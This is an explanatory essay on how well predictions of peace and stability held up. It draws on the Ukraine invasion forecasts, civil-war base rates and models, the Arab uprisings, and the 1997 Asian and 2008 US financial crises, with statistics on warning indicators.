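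Many of the experts who foresaw the attack were badly wrong about the fighting. O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, finds that analysts grossly overestimated Russia's army and expected a quick, decisive war. That error may have helped them predict the invasion, because it brought their view of the war closer to Putin's. The Ukrainian analysts judged better how strongly their country would resist, but this made an attack look less likely to them.

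### What the American and British services relied on

In October 2021 President Biden's senior advisers told him that Russia would attack that winter, though they could not give a date. They drew on satellite images of troop movements, intercepted messages and local sources, according to the Brussels Times' *US warned of Russian invasion for months but EU dithered*, which summarises a reconstruction by the *Washington Post*.

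Officials cited by The Intercept describe a more cautious assessment. The CIA reported in December, and again in January, that Putin had not yet decided to invade, and the intelligence agencies were not convinced that he would until February. The forecast therefore did not depend on early knowledge of a final order, because the agencies could follow the plans and preparations while the decision remained open.

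Some of the preparations were hard to reconcile with many sceptics' view that the large army near the border was a bluff to frighten Ukraine into concessions. Pentagon analysts warned in the autumn that the deployment was much larger and more expensive than a bluff would require. British officials noticed that important units had stayed in Belarus after a September exercise, along with large stocks of ammunition. American officials later tracked medical supplies moving towards the border, including blood, which would be of little use in a show of force.

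The warnings were imperfect. American officials had named 16 February as a possible date, but no invasion came that day. On 18 February Biden correctly predicted that the invasion would come within the week.

Access to secrets explains only part of why some services expected an invasion and others did not. French military intelligence also had a clear picture of the build-up but, according to France's chief of defence staff, thought that conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. The French analysts inferred what Putin would do from the expected costs, while American and British analysts gave more weight to what he was already spending money on.

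### Was the forecast merely unlucky?

A single invasion can't prove that "unlikely" was a bad forecast, and there are reasonable arguments in the forecast's defence. Driedger and Polianskii point out that before 2022 there was far more evidence of the likely costs than of the Russian leadership's readiness to accept them. Russia's earlier assassinations and cyber-attacks abroad could have reflected recklessness or careful calculation, and no study had measured how its attitude to military risk was changing. If Putin made his final decision only in February, nobody could have discovered it in December. The Intercept reported, however, that he may have decided earlier, and that officials would not describe the intelligence behind their view.

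Forecasts by people with no access to secret intelligence weaken this defence. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) records the changing estimate of the forecasters on its public website that Russia would invade during 2022:

| Date | Probability |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% |
| 12 February | 65% |
| 19 February | 75% |
| 22 February | 89% |

Suppose that in mid-January someone thought 10% and 52% were equally likely to be the right probability of an invasion. After the invasion, they should put the chance that 52% was right at 84%. This is moderate evidence against the sceptics, but the comparison makes Metaculus look better than it should, because an attack on a smaller part of Ukraine would also have counted. On 11 February its forecasters gave only an 8% chance that Russian troops would be in Kyiv that year.

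Other platforms also ended with high estimates. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), 174 forecasters gave a final estimate of 89% that Russia would invade with at least 50,000 troops. That estimate may date from after the attack, since the question stayed open until 28 February. A deployment into the separatist-held Donbas would also have counted as an invasion. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) quotes the founder of Insight Prediction, a real-money prediction market, apologizing that its price implied only a 78% chance on the eve of the invasion.

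A poll of American international relations scholars also complicates the claim that most experts were wrong. Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022), in *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, asked whether Russia would use force against Ukraine's military, or in new parts of its territory, within a year. Of the 378 who answered between mid-December and the end of January, 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% did not know. The yes answers would include those from scholars who expected only a limited attack. Many experts evidently expected some kind of attack, and the widespread mistake was ruling out a very large one.

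Public evidence of a large attack was available. In *When Russia Went to War*, Muzyka (2022) recalls warning in late November 2021, from open sources alone, that an attack was "a real possibility". By then Russia had used stored equipment to create a new regiment near the border. Russia had 20 to 25 battalion groups near Ukraine before March 2021, and four or five times as many by the end of January 2022. Muzyka writes that the attack was predictable in hindsight, which is a stronger claim than his November warning. But his work shows that an outside analyst could see reasons to take a large invasion seriously three months ahead.

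Some sceptics stated the assumption their forecast depended on, which gave readers a way to notice when the grounds for reassurance were weakening. Henry Hale, a specialist on Russian public opinion, inferred that there might be no invasion if Putin understood the likely reaction at home, "as one hopes he does". Kagan and colleagues said the northern units still had time to prepare and promised to watch for signs of preparation.

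The errors in the two Ukrainian analyses are harder to attribute to bad luck. The January claim that a large operation could not begin for two or three weeks was correct, but Russia could reduce its troop shortages within weeks, so they were poor grounds for a forecast covering all of 2022. By 12 February, Zagorodnyuk and colleagues reported 20,000 more troops, a working joint command system, and logistical and medical units in place. These included several things they had described as missing in January, yet they wrote that their general assessment had not changed.

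## Civil wars: how much safety a peaceful past gives

Wars between states, like those in Israel and Ukraine, are too rare to show how often predictions of peace based on a missing precondition are correct, but violence within countries breaks out often enough to measure this. Recent violence in the same country is an obvious candidate for the precondition. Someone who expects a country with no political killings for ten years to have none next month will be right almost every time.

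Recent violence is an unusually strong regularity in past civil wars, but it is not a necessary condition. If it were, no country could ever have a first outbreak. Countries that have just stopped fighting often start again, a pattern researchers call the conflict trap.

### The measured record

*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) measures the pattern with monthly data on about 190 countries. It uses death counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, including deaths from terrorist attacks as well as from fighting between armed groups. The paper defines a country as in conflict in any month with at least one such death, and an outbreak as a conflict month that follows a month without conflict. The data contain 2,112 outbreaks in 56,005 country-months, a rate of 3.8%.

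Just after violence ends, the risk that it resumes is close to 40% a month. The risk falls to about 0.5% a month after two years without violence and to about 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of outbreaks came within two years of earlier violence. If the share was exactly 90%, these figures imply that about 78% of the months without an outbreak followed two years without violence. Violence in the past two years therefore predicts outbreaks with high sensitivity and specificity. After two quiet years, the risk is about an eighth of the overall rate, and after ten it is about a twentieth.

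The definition makes the record look somewhat better than it is, because an insurgency that kills someone every other month counts as six outbreaks a year, each soon after the last. Many of the 2,112 outbreaks must be the same conflict pausing and resuming, so far fewer than that are independent. But the definition also makes quiet countries look less safe, since a single death in a terrorist attack counts as an outbreak, even after a decade of peace. The 0.2% is the monthly risk of a first death, and the risk of a full civil war is lower.

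### Which quiet country is next

Mueller and Rauh also tested whether anyone could have forecast the outbreaks. Moving month by month from February 2005 to August 2020, they trained a statistical model on the data up to that point, forecast the next month and checked the result. One version used only conflict history: the time since the last death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths and since the last month with at least 500. Another used only newspaper text, measured as the share of each country's coverage that went to each of 30 topics in more than four million articles. A third used both.

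They scored the forecasts by the area under the curve (AUC). A forecaster has to choose a level of risk above which to issue a warning. A lower threshold catches more outbreaks but raises more false alarms. The curve plots the share of outbreaks caught against the share of quiet months with a false alarm, for every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random month before an outbreak than to a random month before continued peace. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

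| Forecast based on | AUC, all cases | AUC, countries quiet for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Newspaper text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Conflict history predicts outbreaks very well across all cases because it separates countries that have just stopped fighting from countries that have been at peace for decades. Among countries that have been at peace for ten years, it predicts hardly better than guessing, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.63. These countries all lack the same precondition, and it matters very little whether the last death was twelve or thirty years ago. A peaceful past identifies a low-risk group but gives almost no information about which country in it will have the next outbreak.

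The newspapers did contain such information. In quiet countries, they published almost twice as much coverage of terrorism before an outbreak as in peaceful months, and less about trade, transport and the economy. Mueller and Rauh tried adding political institutions, wars in neighbouring countries, child mortality and the prices of 60 commodities, but none consistently improved the forecasts.

Even with a useful ranking, every quiet country looks safe in absolute terms. Suppose a forecaster sets a threshold that catches 70% of outbreaks in quiet countries and raises a false alarm in 25% of the other months, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.79 allows. If the average monthly risk is 0.2%, it is about 0.56% after a warning and about 0.08% without one. Countries with a warning are seven times as likely to have an outbreak as those without, yet more than 99% of warnings are followed by a peaceful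 month.

Whether that difference matters depends on the cost of prevention. Mueller and Rauh assumed that an outbreak does $100 billion of damage, and that a month of prevention costs $1 billion and works one time in four. Under those assumptions, prevention was worth the money once the forecast risk passed 4.7% a month, more than twenty times the average for a quiet country. Ten years of peace is therefore a good reason not to spend $1 billion a month on prevention in a country, unless other evidence greatly raises the risk.

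That other evidence can lead to both false alarms and missed outbreaks. The forecast risk for Lesotho rose during a political crisis in 2014 that included gunfire and an alleged coup attempt, but the Uppsala programme recorded no outbreak there. The programme did record an outbreak in Belarus in August 2020, which the model had not predicted. The estimated risk for Belarus then jumped because the country now had a recent conflict.

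More detailed data do not solve the problem. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Blattman, Dube and colleagues combined two decades of local violence records from Colombia and Indonesia with hundreds of other risk factors. Their models reliably identified the places where violence persisted but were poor at predicting new outbreaks and escalations a year ahead.

### A small monthly risk over ten years

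If a country's risk of civil war stays at 0.2% a month, its chance of avoiding an outbreak is 0.998^12, or 97.6%, over one year and 0.998^120, or 78.6%, over ten. The risk of an outbreak is therefore about 2.4% over one year and 21% over ten. For an investor planning to operate a mine there for thirty years, the risk is 51%.

The constant rate is a simplification, since quiet countries surely differ in their risk. Suppose half of them have no risk at all and the other half have a risk of 0.4% a month. The average is still 0.2%, and about 19% of all the countries would have an outbreak within ten years, close to the earlier figure. But the ten-year risk would be zero for half the countries and 38% for the rest. An adviser who knew only that a country had been peaceful would have to estimate its risk at 19%, which would not match any country's actual risk.

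A forecast that civil war is unlikely is therefore sound for the next month or year in almost any country with a long peace, but much weaker over a decade.

### The task force model and the Arab uprisings

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of scholars funded by the CIA, looked for conditions that distinguish countries about to become unstable from those that are stable. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published its model in 2010. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* describes 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. These were much larger events than Mueller and Rauh's outbreaks, and included civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, abrupt shifts from democracy towards autocracy, and the collapse of central governments. Episodes began in only 1.9% of country-years.

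The researchers compared 117 of the onsets with 351 stable cases from the same regions and years, using data from two years beforehand. They found that they needed only four variables:

- the type of regime
- infant mortality
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority

Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were more than 30 times as high in partial democracies with bitterly divided factions as in full autocracies, which had the lowest estimated risk.

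Goldstone and colleagues also checked whether earlier instability raised the risk of a new episode and found no evidence that it did. But they counted events less than five years apart as one episode, which removes most relapses from the data, so the result contradicts the conflict trap less than it seems to. The remaining cases resemble Mueller and Rauh's group of quiet countries, where conflict history also barely helps to predict new conflict.

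The researchers tested how well an analyst could have used the model from 1995 to 2004 to rank countries each year by their risk two years ahead. Of the 21 onsets in that decade, 18 occurred in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth, which also included 233 false alarms. The remaining countries had 3 onsets in 995 country-years, a risk of 0.3% a year, compared with 1.7% for all the countries in the test. Countries ranked outside the riskiest fifth therefore had a risk more than four-fifths below the average, although an estimate based on three onsets is imprecise.

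The test was only partly independent. The hypothetical analyst estimated each variable's weight from earlier years only, but the researchers had chosen the four variables using data that ran to 2003. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, later found that the model's predictive power had peaked in 1995–2004, the period of the test, and that it did relatively poorly afterwards. Choosing variables that happened to suit those years could explain part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude more broadly that the causes of instability change over time, and they found similar problems in models of armed conflict and nonviolent uprisings.

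The Arab uprisings of 2011 exposed one weakness in the model. They broke out in autocracies, while the model treated full autocracy as the safest type of regime. The absence of factional, half-democratic politics had been a good sign in earlier decades, but mass protest against an entrenched ruler could lead to instability without such politics. Bowlsby and colleagues found, however, that the uprisings did not fully account for the model's decline.

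Other rankings did no better. *Estimating State Instability* (Margolis 2012) compared how four widely used indices had ranked Tunisia, Libya, Egypt and Syria between 2007 and 2010. In one of these, the Failed States Index, the 2010 edition ranked 118 countries as more at risk than Tunisia and 111 as more at risk than Libya. It put Egypt and Syria at higher risk, but almost 50 countries still ranked above each of them. The indices measured current weakness and did not forecast onsets, so they don't test the task force's model, but a policymaker who relied on them would have given the four countries little attention.

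Many regional specialists also expected stability. Muammar Gaddafi had ruled Libya since 1969, and Hosni Mubarak had ruled Egypt since 1981. According to the Stimson Center's *Seismic Shift*, most scholars had concluded after years of study that authoritarian systems could resist demands for reform through coercion, co-optation and partial economic liberalisation. The Middle East Forum's *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring* adds that academics knew the regimes were deeply unpopular but concentrated on explaining why they lasted.

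Such long reigns are weaker evidence than they seem. Libya's forty-one years without a successful revolt are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of one of up to 7% a year. Studying only long-serving rulers also leaves out those who fell early. Besides longevity, the scholars could point to how the regimes bought off or crushed their opponents, but that explanation depended on the army staying loyal. The Stimson Center reports that think-tank scholars had noticed, but not fully assessed, changes in relations between regimes and their militaries.

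### Forecasting systems in 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasting systems still get much of their accuracy from conflicts that have already begun. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) notes that past violence in and around a place has consistently been the strongest predictor of future violence. VIEWS, one of the leading systems, was developed by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. It forecast the most battle deaths in 2026 for Ukraine, with 28,300, followed by Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria (PRIO, 2025). All five already had armed conflicts.

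VIEWS correctly picked seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of ten in 2023. That is useful to an aid agency deciding where to send supplies, but a list copied from the previous year would also do fairly well, because wars tend to continue. The VIEWS results are therefore little evidence of whether the system can spot a first outbreak.

Elaborate models can struggle to beat simple rules even on the easier task. Thirteen research institutions entered a competition to forecast conflict deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, a simple benchmark set by the organisers was ahead of every entry, both for whole countries and for smaller areas.

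False alarms also remain common. WRI's *Conflict Forecast* (2024), updated in November 2025, predicts whether a place will have at least ten conflict deaths in the next twelve months. Half of its warnings are false, even though a conflict already under way counts as a correct prediction. Mueller and Rauh run a separate public system, also called Conflict Forecast, that focuses more on countries without recent violence and uses newspaper text to detect small changes in their risk.

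There have so far been few good tests of language models on quiet countries. In the main test in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection* (2026), models predict whether deaths in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine will rise sharply over the next two weeks. Deaths rose sharply in 21% of cases, about a hundred times the monthly rate of outbreaks in countries quiet for ten years. Good results on such a test would not show that a model can predict a first outbreak.

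*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, could predict the escalation of conflicts in 22 countries, and found that their predictions followed a country's reputation. Llama predicted escalation in every case from countries that English-language media seldom cover. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in every case from the most heavily covered countries and missed all five that occurred. A simple regression that used eleven measures of recent events, but not the country's identity, beat both. The result may not hold for current models, but a peaceful reputation can lead forecasters to make the same error as GPT-4o, which is to treat a country as safe regardless of what is happening there.

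The base rate may also have risen since August 2020, when Mueller and Rauh's figures end. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, reported in its survey for 2026 that the number of conflicts was at its highest since World War II. More ongoing wars do not necessarily mean more outbreaks in countries with a long peace, but they suggest that the historical average of 0.2% a month may now be too low.

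Estimates of risk need a much larger adjustment once a crisis has begun. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) makes this point about wars between states, where the ordinary yearly risk for a randomly chosen pair of countries is almost zero. Among international crises since 1945, 17% reached full-scale war and about another quarter involved serious clashes. Crises that began with a violent act led to serious clashes or war about 61% of the time, compared with about 19% for those that began with a mobilisation or another nonviolent military move.

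## Financial crises: East Asia in 1997, the United States in 2008 and the record since 1950

Banking and currency crises are also common. *Economic Crises* (Furman and Stiglitz, 1998) cites one tally of banking crises in 69 countries since the late 1970s and another of currency crises in at least 87 countries since 1975. With so many cases to study, economists had formed definite ideas about what leads to a crisis, and some of those ideas made East Asia look safe before 1997 and the United States before 2008.

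### Why balanced budgets reassured observers of East Asia

Thailand had long kept its currency, the baht, at about 25 to the dollar. On 2 July 1997, after using up most of its available dollars to defend that rate, it let the baht fall. The crisis spread to Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and South Korea within months.

The standard explanation of currency crises came from a model the economist Paul Krugman published in 1979. In the model, a government promises to exchange its currency for dollars at a fixed rate and keeps dollar reserves to do so. It also spends more than it raises in taxes, and its central bank prints money to cover the difference. People don't want to hold the extra money, so they exchange it for dollars, and the reserves shrink by about as much as the central bank prints.

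With $20 billion in reserves and $2 billion of new money a year, the government could keep its promise for ten years. But the crisis comes sooner, because everyone can see that the currency will lose value once the dollars are gone and wants to sell it before then. Speculators buy all the remaining dollars at once, as soon as the currency would fall without the government's support.

This kind of crisis requires a deficit covered by printing money. Without one, nothing drains the reserves and speculators have no collapse to anticipate. Later models described another kind, in which a government could defend its currency but decides that doing so would harm the economy too much. In 1992, for example, investors correctly judged that Britain would rather protect jobs than keep interest rates high enough to support the pound.

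East Asia seemed safe from both. The five economies had been growing by almost 8% a year, so their governments weren't under pressure to fight unemployment. Krugman wrote in 1998 that just before the crisis all the governments had been "more or less in fiscal balance" and had not been creating credit irresponsibly. Wade and Veneroso, in *The Asian Crisis*, add that inflation was low and that foreign reserves had been stable or rising until recently. Most analysts blamed Latin America's debt crisis of the early 1980s on bad economic policy and government borrowing abroad, and East Asia's public finances looked like the opposite. When the IMF announced a rescue loan for Thailand after the baht fell, it still credited the country with a "strong track record of prudent macroeconomic policies".

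The region's history was reassuring too. Between 1966 and 1996 the economies of Indonesia and Thailand grew every year, and those of South Korea and Malaysia each shrank only once. Most of these countries had been through financial crises before, but the effects were fairly mild and short-lived. Furman and Stiglitz write that almost no one expected a crisis in 1997. They think it was reasonable to believe these economies were sound, given the leading models of the time.

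Those models failed badly in East Asia. Corbett, Irwin and Vines (1999), in *From Asian Miracle to Asian Crisis*, call them "powerless to explain what happened". Krugman (1999), in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises*, found the older model of little relevance to the worst-hit Asian countries but thought it fitted Russia in 1998, where investors correctly saw that a weak government would soon have to print money to pay its bills. An investor who watched only government budgets would have had good warning of Russia's crisis but none of Thailand's.

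### A run on private debt

Private banks and companies owed most of East Asia's debt. Many had borrowed dollars from foreign banks for short periods and put the money into property and other long-term projects at home. This worked as long as the foreign banks kept renewing the loans.

Suppose a country's banks and companies owe foreigners $60 billion within the year, and the country has $40 billion in reserves. Nobody needs the reserves if every lender renews, but if they all demand repayment, only the first two-thirds get their dollars. A lender that suspects the others will demand repayment should therefore try to do so first, even if it thinks the borrowers are sound. Bank runs work the same way, and a balanced government budget does not prevent one.

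The falling currency then made the debts harder to repay. A Thai company that owed $1 million needed 25 million baht to repay it in June 1997 and more than 50 million in January 1998. Companies that could have repaid their debts at the old exchange rate went bankrupt, which gave the remaining lenders good reason to leave too.

According to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects and the Developing Countries 1998/1999*, the reversal in capital flows in the five countries was roughly $100 billion, or 11% of their combined GDP before the crisis. In *The Onset of the East Asian Financial Crisis*, Radelet and Sachs (1998) argue that panic among foreign investors, together with policy mistakes and badly designed rescues, made the collapse much deeper than necessary.

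Markets expected trouble in Thailand by early 1997, but not in the rest of the region. Radelet and Sachs report that several banks that had lent heavily to South Korea in 1997 later said its new membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had given them confidence. But membership did not give Korean borrowers any more dollars to repay short-term loans.

In its statement at the 1997 annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank, Malaysia complained that "sound policies are no guarantee against speculative activities". The policies had been sound by the usual tests, but those tests did not measure how much foreign money could leave at short notice.

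Furman and Stiglitz trace this weakness to governments that opened their financial systems quickly without developing proper supervision. Thirty years of growth were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because banks and companies had been less free to borrow abroad for much of that time.

They also tested a popular rival explanation, that corruption and a lack of transparency had caused the crisis. Some countries with governments and markets far less transparent than East Asia's had no crisis, and some of the most transparent countries had one, so greater transparency would have been a poor reason to expect safety. They found more support for the ratio of short-term debt to reserves, an explanation economists adopted after the older theories had failed.

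### How the warning models performed on 1997

Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, examined how much three models proposed before the crisis would have helped an economist in late 1996. They re-estimated each model with data from before 1997 and compared its forecasts with what happened that year.

None of the three models used short-term foreign debt relative to reserves. Only one, by Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose, included the government's budget. Contrary to the older theory, it found that in developing countries from 1970 to 1996, a budget surplus larger by 1% of GDP went with a risk of a currency crash about 0.8 percentage points higher, other things being equal. This suggests that a balanced budget gave no extra protection after accounting for credit growth. The older theory could still be right, because the model counted credit growth separately, and printing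 money to cover a deficit would show up there.

The Frankel and Rose model was no better than guesswork at ranking countries by how badly they would suffer in 1997. A model that Sachs, Tornell and Velasco had built to explain how Mexico's crisis of December 1994 spread to other countries was also no better than guesswork.

A third model, by Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, did somewhat better. It tracks 15 monthly indicators, including exports, credit growth and how far the exchange rate has moved from its trend. Each indicator gives a signal when it crosses a threshold chosen to minimise the ratio of false signals to correct ones. A later version weights the signals by their past reliability and converts them into a probability of a crisis within 24 months.

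Berg and Pattillo treated a predicted crisis probability above 25% as an alarm and checked 460 country-months between May 1995 and December 1996. A crisis followed within two years of 122 of them, but the model had raised an alarm in only 31 of those. Another 52 alarms were false. The risk of a crisis was 37% after an alarm and 24% without one, compared with 27% overall. When the best of the three models raised no alarm, the risk was only about a tenth lower than average.

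The rankings of individual countries show some of the mistakes. The table gives ranks among 23 countries, where 1 is the most severe crisis or the highest predicted risk.

| Country | Actual severity in 1997 | Predicted by the model | Predicted with two added variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| South Korea | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Indonesia | 3 | 18 | 11 |
| Malaysia | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Philippines | 8 | 1 | 1 |
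| Argentina | 19 | 12 | 17 |
| Mexico | 20 | 13 | 14 |

The model rated Thailand as safer than Argentina and Mexico. It gave all three a crisis risk below 17% throughout 1996, which proved reasonable for Argentina and Mexico but badly misleading for Thailand. The model left out two variables that economists already considered important before 1997: the current account deficit, which is roughly what a country must finance from abroad each year, and the money supply relative to reserves. Adding them would have made Thailand and Indonesia look considerably riskier, but Malaysia safer.

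Furman and Stiglitz also applied the Kaminsky model to East Asia and found some successes but many false alarms. They suspected that even the successes were partly an artefact of comparing each country with its own past, which can make a small change in a stable economy look extreme. Berg and Pattillo defended this method with an analogy for which they thank Stiglitz. They point out that a doctor may well ask whether a patient has lost weight instead of comparing the patient with a standard chart.

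Knowing about short-term debt would not have solved the forecasting problem either. Berg and Pattillo added the ratio of reserves to short-term foreign debt to the Frankel and Rose model. The ratio helped to predict crises in the data up to 1996, but the model still produced no useful forecast for 1997. Aaron Tornell revised the Sachs model after the Asian crisis and got good "predictions" of 1997 from the earlier Mexican episode. Other researchers then found that his version performed poorly on 1998.

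Berg and Pattillo suggest that familiar warning signs also stop working because policymakers often correct whatever was most obviously wrong before the last crisis. If governments balance their budgets because deficits led to crises in Latin America, more of the later crises will happen in countries with balanced budgets. Egypt had to search for a way to fight without bombers in 1973, but nobody in East Asia was trying to cause a crisis without a deficit. Lenders and borrowers were doing profitable business that no one had restricted.

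### House prices and bank runs in the United States

In July 2005 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, told CNBC that a nationwide fall in house prices was unlikely and that the United States had never had one. Prices had in fact fallen during the Great Depression, but there had been no large national decline since.

This mattered because banks had combined mortgages from many parts of the country into securities. Such a security is safe if house prices slump in one region but hold up in others. Suppose a security contains mortgages from ten regions, each with a 10% chance of a slump. The chance that at least five regions slump is about 0.16% if the slumps are independent, but 10% if prices in all ten regions rise and fall together. Investors who treated these securities as very safe were relying on house prices not slumping nationally.

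A long record without a national fall in house prices was weaker evidence that one was unlikely than it sounded. Even if there had been 65 years without a fall, each an independent test, the usual 95% upper bound on the risk would be 4.5% a year, or about one in five over five years. The years were not independent, and few of them resembled 2005, when prices had been rising unusually fast, driven by borrowing. National house prices fell by more than a fifth between 2006 and 2012.

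Many people also believed that deposit insurance had ended bank runs. The federal government had insured bank deposits since 1934, and in early 2008 the limit was $100,000 for most accounts. Depositors whose money is insured have no reason to rush to the bank when others do. The insurance worked well for the people it covered, most of whom left their money in the bank in 2008.

But by then, much of the financial system depended on uninsured short-term loans. Investment banks borrowed heavily through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a bank sells bonds to a lender and promises to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The lender usually lends a little less than the bonds are worth and keeps them if the bank fails.

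Lenders who become nervous can refuse to renew the loan or demand more collateral. If they will lend only $80 against $100 of bonds instead of $95, the bank must find another $15 immediately. It may have to sell bonds, which pushes down their price and makes other lenders nervous about them. A bank that has used overnight loans to buy assets it can't sell quickly is then in much the same position as a bank in the 1930s with depositors queuing at the door.

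Lenders were nervous about mortgage losses, and nobody could be sure which institutions held them. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that had lent to Lehman, announced that its shares were worth less than the $1 investors expected to get back. Investors began pulling money out of similar funds, which stopped lending to banks and companies. Within days the Treasury offered a temporary guarantee for such funds, in effect insuring another kind of deposit.

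*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) quotes Bernanke's later description of the 2008 crisis as "an old-fashioned run in new clothes". The precondition for a run had been present all along, because institutions were financing long-term assets with money that lenders could withdraw at any moment. People who watched only insured deposits were looking at the part of the system where the government had already solved this problem. The insurance may have helped the uninsured part to grow, since uninsured funds could attract savers by paying more than insured accounts.

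### The red zone

After the crisis, leading officials described such events as unpredictable. Timothy Geithner, a former Treasury secretary, wrote that they "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". Greenwood and colleagues tested this view with data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They used a list of crises compiled by Baron, Verner and Xiong. On that list, a crisis begins when bank shares fall by more than 30% and many banks fail, or when lenders withdraw large amounts of short-term funding.

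They defined a "red zone" in which both credit and asset prices have grown fast over the previous three years. A country can enter it in two ways:

- **Business red zone:** the debt of non-financial businesses, relative to GDP, has grown by more than in 80% of the country-years in the data (about 9 percentage points), and inflation-adjusted share prices have grown by more than in two-thirds of them (about 30%).
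- **Household red zone:** household debt relative to GDP and inflation-adjusted house prices have passed the same two percentile thresholds (about 7.6 percentage points and 13.5%).

The table shows how often a crisis began within the next three years. The figure for all years outside the business red zone comes from *Predictable Financial Crises?* (Greenwood, 2024), a set of slides on the same research.

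| Situation | Crisis within three years |
|---|---|
| Both red zones at once | 78.9% |
| Business red zone | 45.3% |
| Household red zone | 36.8% |
| All years | 12.0% |
| All years outside the business red zone | 9.9% |
| Normal times | about 7% |

Crises began in 4% of country-years. If years were independent, the risk of a crisis within three years would be 11.5%, close to the measured 12%. The risk was about two-fifths lower in normal times, so normal times are useful evidence against a crisis but far from a guarantee.

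The 7% applies only to "normal times", when neither credit nor asset prices were growing fast, and not to every year outside the red zone. A country whose business debt had grown fast but whose share prices had not was outside the business red zone, but still had about a 19% risk of a crisis within three years. An analyst who knows only that a country is outside the business red zone should use the 9.9%, which is less than a fifth below the average.

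The absence of a red zone is more informative if an analyst checks for both types over several years. Of the 50 crises, 32 followed a business or household red zone within the previous three years (a sensitivity of 64%), and the other 18 did not. The next table applies the same method to each type of red zone and to a looser "yellow zone", which requires only that debt growth is in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds. The last column is calculated from the counts that Greenwood and colleagues report.

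| Warning sign in the previous three years | Crises that followed it (sensitivity) | Quiet years without it (specificity) | Risk of a crisis in a year without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 40% | 89% | 2.7% |
| Household red zone | 48% | 84% | 2.5% |
| Either red zone | 64% | 79% | 1.8% |
| Either yellow zone | 82% | 41% | 1.7% |

After three years without either red zone, the risk of a crisis in the following year was less than half the average. The yellow zone preceded nine more crises than the red zones did, but its absence is barely more reassuring, because well over half of the years without a crisis also followed a yellow zone.

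Of the nine crises that followed neither kind of zone, seven came soon after an earlier crisis in the same country, such as Japan's in 1997 and 2001. A banking system that is still weak can relapse without a new boom, much as countries that have just stopped fighting often start again. Only two of the 50 crises began in a country with neither a yellow zone nor another recent crisis. The absence of both looks very reassuring, but this pattern was found by examining the crises that the zones missed, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

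### What the red zone would have warned of before 2008

The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, with house prices and household debt rising together. Anyone watching for that combination would have been worried, while others took comfort from the lack of a national fall in house prices. Taking into account how many other countries were also in a red zone, Greenwood and colleagues estimated that the risk of an American crisis within three years rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006.

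Their list dates the crisis to 2007, so the warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms because no crisis began within three years of them. An official who acted on the first warning would have had to defend that decision for several years before the crisis began.

A warning sign defined in 2022 may fit a crisis in 2007 only because of hindsight, so Greenwood and colleagues checked for this in several ways. When they set each year's thresholds using only data available by then, the risk of a crisis was 34 percentage points higher in the business red zone, instead of 38, and 24 points higher in the household red zone, instead of 30. Leaving out the 2008 crisis hardly changed the result for businesses and strengthened it for households. The basic idea also predated that crisis, since Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe showed in 2002 that fast growth in credit and asset prices had predicted banking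 crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999.

So a better precondition was available, at least to people who had read that research. It would have been a good reason not to feel safe, although it could not have given the date of the crisis or made a crisis certain. Only 61 of the 170 country-years in either red zone preceded a crisis within three years, so most were false alarms.

Germany was nowhere near a red zone in 2007, yet it had a crisis in 2008. German banks had bought American mortgage securities and relied on short-term funding from international markets, so a housing boom in another country could hurt them. In 2007 a third of the countries in the data were in the business red zone and 36% in the household red zone. Taking these shares into account, Greenwood and colleagues estimate that Germany had a 37% risk of a crisis within three years.

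That estimate is less secure than the ones based on each country's own boom, because business red zones have spread across many countries only three times in recent decades, and household red zones only twice. Much of the evidence that booms abroad matter comes from the 2008 crisis. Even so, treating Germany's caution at home as protection would have been a mistake, because its banks were exposed to borrowers in other countries.

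### How long the reassurance lasts

Conditions during a boom can be rightly reassuring about the next year but alarming about the next four. The risk of a crisis after a business red zone was 13% within one year, 27% within two and 45% within three. Greenwood and colleagues define a severe recession as a fall in GDP of at least about 2%. In their data, no country had one in the first year after a business red zone, but 40% had one within four years. A forecaster who saw a strong economy and predicted no severe recession in the next year would have been right every time, and might have concluded that the boom was harmless.

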